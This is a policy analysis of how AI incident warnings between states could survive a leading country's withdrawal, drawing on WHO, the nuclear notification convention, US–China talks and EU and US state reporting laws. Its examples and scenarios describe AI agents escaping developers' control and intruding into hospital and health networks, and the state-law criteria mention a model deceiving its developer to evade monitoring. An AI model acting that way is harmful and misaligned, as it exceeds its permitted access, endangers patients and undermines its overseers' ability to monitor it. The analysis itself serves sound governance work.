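Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, but the US government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no written statement from the summit that mentioned this agreement. Nine months earlier, both countries had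 declined to join the A Coruña declaration on responsible military use of AI. In 2024, by contrast, the public accounts of President Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima included a narrower promise on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Neither government has announced sending or receiving a warning. Outsiders would see much the same thing if a confidential channel were working well. But on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, so it had probably not been used by then.

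### How easily the channel could lapse

Either government could abandon the channel by not answering. It has no treaty behind it, no notice period for withdrawal and, so far, no announced permanent staff.

The two countries' military contacts show how this can happen, and that China, like the United States, might walk away. In August 2022 the Chinese government suspended a hotline with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The dispute over Taiwan also led China to suspend talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, held under a 1998 agreement. They resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US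 and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

Talks on AI have lapsed before. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI risk, and no second round is known to have followed. The "first dialogue" that China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 was the first within the trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

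The AI dialogue benefits from being part of the trade talks because Bessent and He already meet often, and both governments want those meetings to continue. But a trade dispute could end the AI dialogue too. The Straits Times described new US limits on technology exports in November, a Chinese threat of countermeasures and a trade truce that runs out in January. Leaving chip controls out of the alert proposal gives it some protection, but if officials stopped meeting about tariffs, they would probably not meet about AI either.

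Military communication between the US and China is recovering for now. Defence officials held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the planned memorandum has moved slowly, partly because US officials disagree.

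### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

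The accord shows that the administration will accept, at home, a promise by companies that no regulator enforces. It could also matter abroad, because the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and an auditor might uncover one that a company had missed or kept to itself. But none of the accord's three reported elements requires a company to tell the government about an incident, and no federal law imposes a general duty to do so.

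The prompt warnings Bessent promised therefore depend on companies volunteering the news. That may work for a spectacular failure at one of the six companies, whose executives can reach the White House in minutes. It is less likely to work for a puzzling event that company lawyers want to investigate first, or for a developer outside the accord.

### China's proposals and its own rules

China presents itself as the defender of global AI governance. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, called for an international institution under the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. An action plan published alongside Li's proposal called on countries to share information about AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. That call is the closest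 either leading state has come to proposing a multilateral warning system.

These proposals have so far committed China to little. None of them sets a reporting deadline, lists reportable events or gives other countries a right to ask questions, so China could stay silent about a dangerous incident without breaking any rule it has proposed. Basing an organisation in Shanghai would also give China influence over its agenda and staff. China's support for the existing outbreak rules did not prevent delays in early 2020, so its general enthusiasm for global governance is weak evidence of how it would behave in an AI emergency. Its vote for the UN panel is slightly stronger evidence, since the panel could publish findings that China dislikes.

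#### Reporting inside China

China has strict domestic reporting rules for cyber incidents, which would cover some AI emergencies. Rules from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. By comparison, California's law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

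The Chinese deadlines apply to whoever runs the affected network. A Chinese hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent within hours, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer would have to tell anyone if its agent broke into a hospital in Indonesia. Separate Chinese rules on generative AI from 2023 require companies to report illegal content that their services produce, which is a different problem from intrusions.

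The Chinese government would still probably learn of a major incident at one of its developers sooner than the US government would learn of one at a US developer, because Chinese companies have more to fear from hiding one. As a result, China may know more and choose what to pass on through the channel, while the United States may want to warn China but lack the facts.

### Which objections to WHO recur for AI

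The US objections to WHO and to international AI rules overlap, but the emphasis is different.

| Objection | Against WHO and its rules | Against international AI rules | Recurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost authority | "Unelected global actors" would influence US policy | "Centralized control and global governance" of AI | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Speech | The misinformation duty could justify censorship | Vance's warning about "authoritarian censorship" | Yes |
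| Chinese influence | WHO defers to China | Limits on AI would help China win | In a different form |
| Cost | Dues far higher than China's | Hardly mentioned | Not so far |
| Burden on industry | A minor theme, mostly about patents | The main theme | Yes, and much stronger |

#### Lost authority and speech

Kratsios's speech closely resembled US criticism of WHO. He contrasted the "independence and sovereignty of nations" with management by bureaucrats, and he listed "social equity" among the ideological fixations he thought were holding back AI. A year later, the US delegation objected to the repeated use of "equity" in the UN's pandemic declaration.

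The same list included "so-called existential risk", the idea that AI might destroy humanity or permanently disable it. That would be a poor starting point for any agreement on AI emergencies, but this part of the US position has softened. By November 2026 Bessent was speaking of protecting both countries from the risks of advanced AI.

The argument about speech would be weak against a narrow reporting duty, because a notice that an AI agent has entered a hospital network does not restrict anyone's opinions. It would become a serious objection if a regime also treated false or offensive output as a reportable incident, as some governments might want.

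#### Chinese influence

The complaint about China has changed the most. Trump at first dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese state media attacked similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as scaremongering meant to keep the United States ahead. Within weeks, the two governments had agreed to a warning channel with each other.

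The US government complained that China could sway WHO, which then advised everyone, including the United States. That complaint does not apply to a bilateral channel with China, which has no organisation to sway. US officials can benefit from such a channel even if they distrust every message China sends. By the same reasoning, they would probably oppose a global AI body with a strong Chinese role, and would almost certainly oppose one with its headquarters in Shanghai.

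#### Cost and industry

Cost has hardly come up because no AI body has a budget like WHO's. If an AI body charged members according to the size of their economies, the old complaint about American and Chinese dues would probably return. That objection would be among the easier ones to meet, since a small notification office would cost far less than a health agency.

The burden on industry is harder to deal with. Reporting an outbreak places little burden on American companies, but an AI report would usually draw on a developer's own records. Vance and Trump have both made the freedom of US developers their main argument, and Trump's phrase at Shenzhen, "control or stifle", is broad enough to cover a reporting duty. The companies are not all opposed, however. OpenAI supported mandatory breach reporting in its Australian testimony.

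The largest objection to WHO, its record during COVID-19, has no equivalent yet, because no international body has mishandled an AI disaster.

### What the WHO exit predicts

The United States left WHO and rejected its amended rules, which can be read as a sign that it will refuse any multilateral duty to report AI emergencies. Its vote against the UN's scientific panel strongly supports this reading, because a government that objects to a committee of experts writing reports seems unlikely to let an international body set it a reporting deadline.

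But nobody is known to have asked the United States to accept an international duty to report AI emergencies, so it has not refused one. In its statements, it has attacked regulation, control and governance. A duty to report would not regulate models, and each government would still decide how to respond to an incident. The United States also accepts similar duties in other fields. It remains a party to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it has not given notice that it is leaving the older health regulations. These examples are weaker evidence that it would accept a new duty than they may seem, because staying in an old agreement, unlike joining a new one, requires no decision.

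The other reading, that the exit predicts a preference for bilateral arrangements the United States can easily leave, fits more of the evidence. After leaving WHO, the government signed about 30 health agreements with individual countries. On AI, it proposed a channel to one country and a voluntary accord to six companies. In September 2026, its delegation's list of acceptable forms of health cooperation began with "bilateral".

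The word "bilateral" is slightly too narrow. The New Delhi declaration had more than 80 participants. In November Trump joined Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in a statement that covered UN reform and the jurisdiction of international courts. He had also used the September summit to call for arms control talks among the same three countries, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The administration seems less concerned with the number of countries involved than with avoiding a standing body that can judge its conduct or build up expectations over time.

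The second reading is therefore better, and it leaves some room for a multilateral duty to report. The Trump administration might accept a short agreement among ten states to warn each other directly, with no secretariat and an easy exit, but it would almost certainly reject a duty owed to a UN body. The two readings lead to different conclusions only about agreements of the first kind, and no government is known to have proposed one.

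The WHO exit adds only a little to what US officials have already said about AI. The US refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration within weeks of the exit order. The same people made both decisions for overlapping reasons, so the two are better understood as products of one outlook than as cause and effect. The health case is more useful as evidence of how long a US position might last.

### The countries a two-state channel leaves out

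Bessent described the dialogue as a way to protect the United States and China and to prevent misunderstandings between them. The channel is similar in purpose to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was meant to prevent war between them and did not directly help other countries.

The duty Bessent outlined depends on whose model is involved, regardless of where the harm occurs. If an American AI agent disrupted hospital payments in Brazil, the US government might tell China so that Chinese officials would not suspect a cyberattack, but the announced terms would not require either government to tell Brazil. Chinese officials could therefore learn the cause before the Brazilian officials deciding whether to disconnect the hospitals.

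Brazil would also be unable to use the channel itself. It could notice the disruption, as the British government noticed the hantavirus cluster, but it could not send an alert through it or ask whether an American or Chinese developer had recently lost control of an agent. It would have to approach each government separately and hope for an answer. The duty to report would also not cover models from third countries. If a French company's system caused an emergency in the United States, neither party would have to report it.

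The US government could pass warnings to its allies, with whom it already shares intelligence, and China could do the same for its partners. But the US apparently did not warn Australia, one of its closest intelligence partners, of the Medicare intrusion. Countries with weaker ties would have less reason to expect a warning. China's proposed organisation is meant to appeal to these countries, but it has offered them a place in discussions without a right to warnings.

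## Designing AI notification to survive the exit of a leading state

No agreement can make a leading AI state keep reporting, but its drafters can limit how much other countries lose when that state stops. The most useful measures would probably be laws that make companies report whether or not their own government takes part, and a short treaty that deals only with warnings. Capping contributions or threatening to cut off alerts would help less.

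Proposals published in 2026 for AI incident warnings mostly concern how to get the United States and China talking, and none appears to cover what should happen if either country leaves. The options therefore come from health and nuclear rules, and applying them to AI is an inference.

### The nuclear accident convention

In April 1986 Swedish monitors detected radiation from the Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet government announced it. Five months later governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a treaty of 17 articles that requires warnings and little else.

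The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. It covers company-run facilities as well as government ones. The state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then send details such as the suspected cause, the amount of material released and the weather, with updates as the emergency develops. Each state must keep a contact point open at all hours.

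The IAEA forwards these messages. The convention gives it no power to declare an emergency or recommend measures, and sets up no yearly meeting or dues. A separate treaty covers help with the response, so a state can refuse that treaty and still accept the duty to warn.

Both leading AI states belong to the nuclear accident notification convention. China ratified it in 1987 and the United States in 1988, and each opted out of compulsory dispute settlement, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A party can leave on one year's notice, but the database records no withdrawals. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations, including WHO.

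This record is weaker evidence than it seems. No accident since 1986 has spread radiation abroad on Chernobyl's scale, and no US accident since 1988 seems to have threatened another country. A government has little reason to leave a treaty that it has hardly ever had to apply. The United States also values the IAEA's other work, above all its inspections of other countries' nuclear programmes, and this may be a better explanation than the convention for why the administration has stayed in the agency.

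Nuclear accidents are also easier to report than AI emergencies. Governments license reactors and know where each one is, and neighbours can measure the fallout. An AI agent might be running on rented servers in four countries, and its developer's government might know nothing about it. The convention is therefore fair evidence that the United States would accept a narrow duty to warn, but weak evidence that such a duty would produce many AI reports.

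#### Military accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India called this a serious defect and ratified only because the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to report such accidents voluntarily. The United Kingdom repeated its promise in writing when it ratified. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, including those with no effect abroad.

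An AI treaty would probably have the same gap, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a legal duty to report failures of military AI. The nuclear case suggests that a voluntary pledge can bring in states that object to a legal duty.

### Opt-in or opt-out

The nuclear convention uses the opt-in rule throughout. It took effect 31 days after adoption because only three states had to accept it, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority and then binds only the states that accept it.

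WHO's opt-out rule bound far more countries from the start than an opt-in rule would have. But it also treated silence as consent, which was the US government's most accurate complaint, and its deadline forced a new administration to take a position within six months of entering office.

Wide coverage matters less for AI than for disease, because most of the reports would have to come from two countries. If one of them chose to join, a later president would have one less argument for leaving, so new duties should be opt-in. An opt-out rule would still suit small technical changes, such as a new field on the report form, which would otherwise wait years for ratification.

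Opt-in is slow, and it leaves states under different versions of the rules, as with the health regulations. A leading state might never join. Drafters could make the treaty conditional on US and Chinese ratification, but that would give either country a veto. A low ratification threshold, like that of the 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification, would let other states start without them. The system would collect few reports at first, but it would already be running when a friendlier government took office in Washington.

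### Notice periods and unfinished emergencies

The United States stopped cooperating with WHO and paying it long before its one-year notice period ended, so a notice period alone offers little protection.

Only a notice period of about four years would reliably leave the final decision to the next president. With two years' notice, a president who acted on the first day would still complete the exit halfway through the term. But governments might refuse to join if they had to accept a four-year period. One year is probably enough, provided that the duty to notify takes so little effort that officials have no reason to stop early.

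#### Events that began before the exit

The nuclear convention does not mention accidents that are still under way when a state leaves. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose before it took effect, so a state that should have reported an accident in the eleventh month of its notice period would probably still have to. But the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, and a departing government would readily dispute this. An AI agreement should require a state to report any event that began before its exit took effect, and to send updates until the event is over.

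The difficulty is deciding when an event began. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face back to May. If a US exit had taken effect in June, the attack would count as starting after the exit under a rule based on the date of the harm, but before it under a rule based on the date the developer first lost control. The second rule is harder to apply because the evidence is in the developer's records, but it is the better choice. The first would let a government escape the duty to notify when a failure began before its exit but did no damage until afterwards.

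Think Global Health proposed that Argentina make a binding promise to keep reporting outbreaks. An AI treaty could go further by making such a promise part of its exit clause. A state that left could then give up its vote and seat and stop paying dues, but it would still have a duty to warn about emergencies that put lives at risk abroad. Nobody could force it to comply, but its officials would at least have a legal reason to send a warning, which the CDC scientists who called colleagues in Geneva in 2026 did not have.

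Making part of a treaty permanent would make hesitant governments less willing to join.

### Warnings without advice

The US government complained that WHO's advice was hard to refuse, and it would have less reason to make that complaint about an office that only forwards messages.

The office would check that a notice was genuine, send it to all members and keep the contact list up to date. It would not declare emergencies, judge a developer's conduct or recommend that countries cut off a model. Governments that wanted such advice could get it under a separate agreement, which the United States could decline to join without leaving the warning system.

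The United States voted against a UN panel whose only job is to publish assessments, and some officials might see even a forwarding office as the first step towards a regulator. But the US government has accepted the IAEA as a forwarding office for 38 years.

The separation would disadvantage countries with few experts. If a small state's government learned that an AI agent was spreading through hospital software, it would need to know whether to disconnect its own hospitals, and the notice might not help it decide. The nuclear convention partly covers this need by letting a country at risk ask the notifying state for more information, and that state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". An AI treaty should copy that rule.

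It should also go beyond the nuclear text by allowing the office to ask a government whether an event started in its territory, since the victims may not be able to tell where it began. The health regulations already let WHO ask governments such questions.

### Many small funders

To avoid depending on one member as WHO did on the United States, an organisation has to cap the share of both dues and voluntary contributions that any member provides, and be willing to turn money down. The usual remedy caps only dues, but more than four-fifths of the US money was voluntary, so that cap would have left most of WHO's dependence intact.

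Losing US funding would matter less to an AI warning office than to WHO, because the office would be small. If it cost $10 million a year (an assumed figure) and the United States paid 22 percent, as it did of WHO's dues, a US exit would leave a gap of $2.2 million a year. If each member's share were capped at 5 percent, the gap would be $500,000. A reserve of a few million dollars would cover either loss for at least a year.

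Developers could also pay for an international notification office. A new Illinois law charges large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of administering it, and an international office could ask its members to collect a similar fee. But most frontier developers are American, so the office would still depend on the United States through its companies.

A cap also shifts costs to countries that build no frontier models and did not create the risk, and some of them would reasonably object. However, the US complaint about China's low WHO dues would be much weaker if both countries paid the same capped amount.

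### Who gets the alerts

An AI regime would probably not withhold urgent alerts from a state that had stopped reporting, but it could withhold other benefits.

The nuclear convention makes a similar distinction:

- The first notice goes to any country that may be affected, whether or not it is a party.
- The IAEA sends later details, on request, to parties and to its own member states.
- Only an affected party can demand answers from the state where the accident happened.

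An AI treaty could likewise send warnings to everyone, such as an alert that an agent is attacking hospital systems. Only members that report would get access to the technical file, the archive of past incidents and the right to question another government. A government that left would lose these benefits, but the loss would not put anyone in danger.

The loss would be modest for the United States, which could learn a good deal from its own companies and intelligence agencies. It would be larger for China or for a mid-sized country thinking of following a leading state out. The main risk is that the line between an urgent alert and a technical file is hard to draw in advance, since a description of the flaw an attacker is using could be either.

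### A status for absent members

WHO improvised the "inactive member" label that eased the Soviet bloc's return, and its members have left the status of the United States unclear. An AI agreement could define an inactive status in advance. A state that left would stop paying and voting, but its contact point would stay on the list, it would still get urgent alerts, and it could voluntarily send reports. Article 3 of the nuclear convention, which lets states report accidents they have no duty to report, is a model for this voluntary reporting.

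A state that leaves an AI notification agreement should be able to rejoin by sending one letter. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a new party is bound 30 days after it deposits its acceptance, and Article 13 lets a state apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime. The Netherlands and North Korea both did so in 1986, though North Korea never ratified. A US president who wanted to rejoin an AI agreement could use a similar clause on the first day in office and settle later whether the Senate had to consent again.

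If returning were easy, a president might also be quicker to give notice of withdrawal, because the damage would look temporary. That risk seems worth accepting given the recent US record of leaving and rejoining. The US will probably reverse course again whatever the treaty says, and a clear status would shorten the gaps in its participation.

Common report forms would also help. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the EU's incident rules aim to match, "wherever possible", a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require the same four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. American developers will therefore collect this information even if their government belongs to no international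 system.

### Duties that bind companies

A government can withdraw from a treaty by sending a letter, but withdrawal does not repeal the laws of other governments or of its own states. Four such laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
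| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Sharing | National authorities in the EU; some foreign regulators | State bodies and the federal government | "Other governmental entities" | State bodies and the federal government |

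In the three states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. None of the four laws depends on US membership in any international body.

#### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems in high-risk uses.

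The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents under Article 55. The deadlines come from a code of practice published in July 2025. A company has two days to report after becoming aware that its model has, or is reasonably suspected to have, seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, as the law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the longest deadline is 15 days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that the company must send follow-up reports until it has resolved the incident.

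In the Australian case, a five-day rule would have brought OpenAI's message forward by more than three weeks, to about 17 August.

The code is voluntary. A company that does not sign it must still report under the Act, but without fixed deadlines. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves open. It is also unclear how the rules apply to tests on unreleased models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* interprets the code's duties as covering a model's whole life, including before release, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act itself extends.

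Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with them. If an AI treaty contained such an arrangement, the AI Office could send Brazil or Kenya a report about an American model even if the United States had left the treaty.

#### The state laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their definitions are nearly identical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July.

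The threshold for reporting is high. A company must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it kills or injures someone. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it must report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk. The Australian breach would almost certainly not have qualified, and the Hugging Face attack could have qualified only as deception.

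The other limit is on who can receive the reports. California's emergency office may send a report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar list. Neither law mentions foreign governments. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) that could include a foreign ministry, though its drafters may have meant only American agencies. All three states will publish yearly summaries, but these will be anonymous and too late to serve as warnings.

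No state law stops a developer from warning a foreign government directly. But the fines for failing to report at all are small for companies this large, up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

#### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws. The Trump administration has tried to do so without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states and a statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither can cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

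The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is a more serious threat. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from placing new incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. The full revised text was still not public ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a sweeping override of state laws looks less likely from January.

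One clear benefit of a federal reporting law is that the US government would learn of incidents that developers can now keep from it. PYMNTS reported on 22 November, in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee AI risks of national and international scope and the states to keep control over how people use AI.

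A purely federal system, however, would be the worst arrangement for surviving a US exit, because every American report would go to the government that had stopped sharing them. The California and Illinois laws already allow something close to this. If either state recognises a federal rule as equivalent, a developer can comply with that rule instead, even if it does not require sending the state a copy.

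#### Trade pressure

The European rules are vulnerable to outside pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A US government that had left an AI treaty because it disliked foreign oversight could easily target the EU's reporting duty next. The EU might keep the law but enforce it leniently, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Developers could also withhold their newest models from the European market, so that the duty would not apply to those models.

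A European reporting duty would help considerably even if it missed many American events. In the coverage model, countries learn of 52 percent of AI emergencies after a US exit, but 69 percent if European rules bring in reports of 40 percent of American events.

### One exit and two emergencies

Suppose the United States belongs to an AI notification agreement and gives one year's notice of withdrawal on 1 February 2027. Two emergencies follow, one beginning on 1 October 2027, before the withdrawal takes effect, and the other on 1 April 2028, after it. In each, a Californian developer loses control of an AI agent, which disrupts hospitals in several countries, including EU members, and injures patients. The model is on sale in Europe and in all three US states, and the developer has signed the EU code.

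One version of the agreement copies WHO's rules. The other, layered version combines a narrow treaty, the company laws and the US–China channel. The treaty requires a member to pass on what it learns about an emergency that began elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Month 8 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-style | US government to the central body | 24 hours after assessing the event | Yes | No |
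| WHO-style | Governments of the countries harmed to the central body | 24 hours after assessing the event | Yes | Yes |
| Layered: treaty | US government to the central body | 24 hours after assessing the event | Yes, with updates until the emergency ends | No |
| Layered: treaty | Any other member that learns of the event to the central body | 24 hours after assessing the event | Yes | Yes |
| Layered: company law | Developer to a suitable US authority | 24 hours after discovering the danger to life | Yes | Yes, unless Congress overrides the states |
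| Layered: company law | Developer to the EU AI Office | 2 days after becoming aware | Yes | Yes |
| Layered: company law | Developer to the New York and Illinois offices | 72 hours after it has reason to believe that the incident occurred | Yes | Yes, unless Congress overrides the states |
| Layered: company law | Developer to California's emergency office | 15 days after discovery | Yes | Yes, unless Congress overrides the states |
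| Layered: bilateral | US government to China | "Promptly"; no hours published | Promised | Promised, while the channel lasts |

#### Month 8

The United States is still bound under both the WHO-style agreement and the layered version, but it might not report. It may have stopped cooperating in February, as it did with WHO, and under the WHO-style agreement the developer has no duty to tell anyone. Under the layered version, the developer must alert a US authority within one day and the AI Office within two, so other governments would hear of the emergency even if US officials said nothing. If the emergency lasted past 1 February 2028, the United States would still owe updates.

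#### Month 14

Under the WHO-style agreement, several countries would report failing hospitals, but none of them would necessarily know the cause. The central body could ask the United States, which would not be obliged to answer.

Under the layered version, a developer that discovered the problem at 9 a.m. on a Monday would have to tell the AI Office by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The EU would then have 24 hours after assessing the report to warn the other members, so if everyone used the full time, they would hear on Thursday at the earliest. The EU would have to be a party in its own right, as the European Atomic Energy Community is to the nuclear convention. Three days is slow when patients are in danger, though the Commission could shorten the deadline for ongoing incidents. But the warning would include the cause, so hospitals would know which system to block.

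If China left, less incident reporting would remain than if the United States did. Chinese developers that sell models in the EU would still have to report to the AI Office, but China's incident rules send reports to Chinese authorities. China also has no counterpart to the California law that operates independently of the national government.

The layered arrangement is weakest for models that a company is still testing, and both the Hugging Face and the Australian incidents came from such models. The European duty may not cover them. The US state laws do cover a developer's internal use of its models, but those in California and Illinois do not provide for sending a report abroad. Legislators could fix that with one sentence allowing the state office to warn a foreign government when people in its country are in danger. The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign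 powers without Congress's consent, but a single warning is probably not an agreement.
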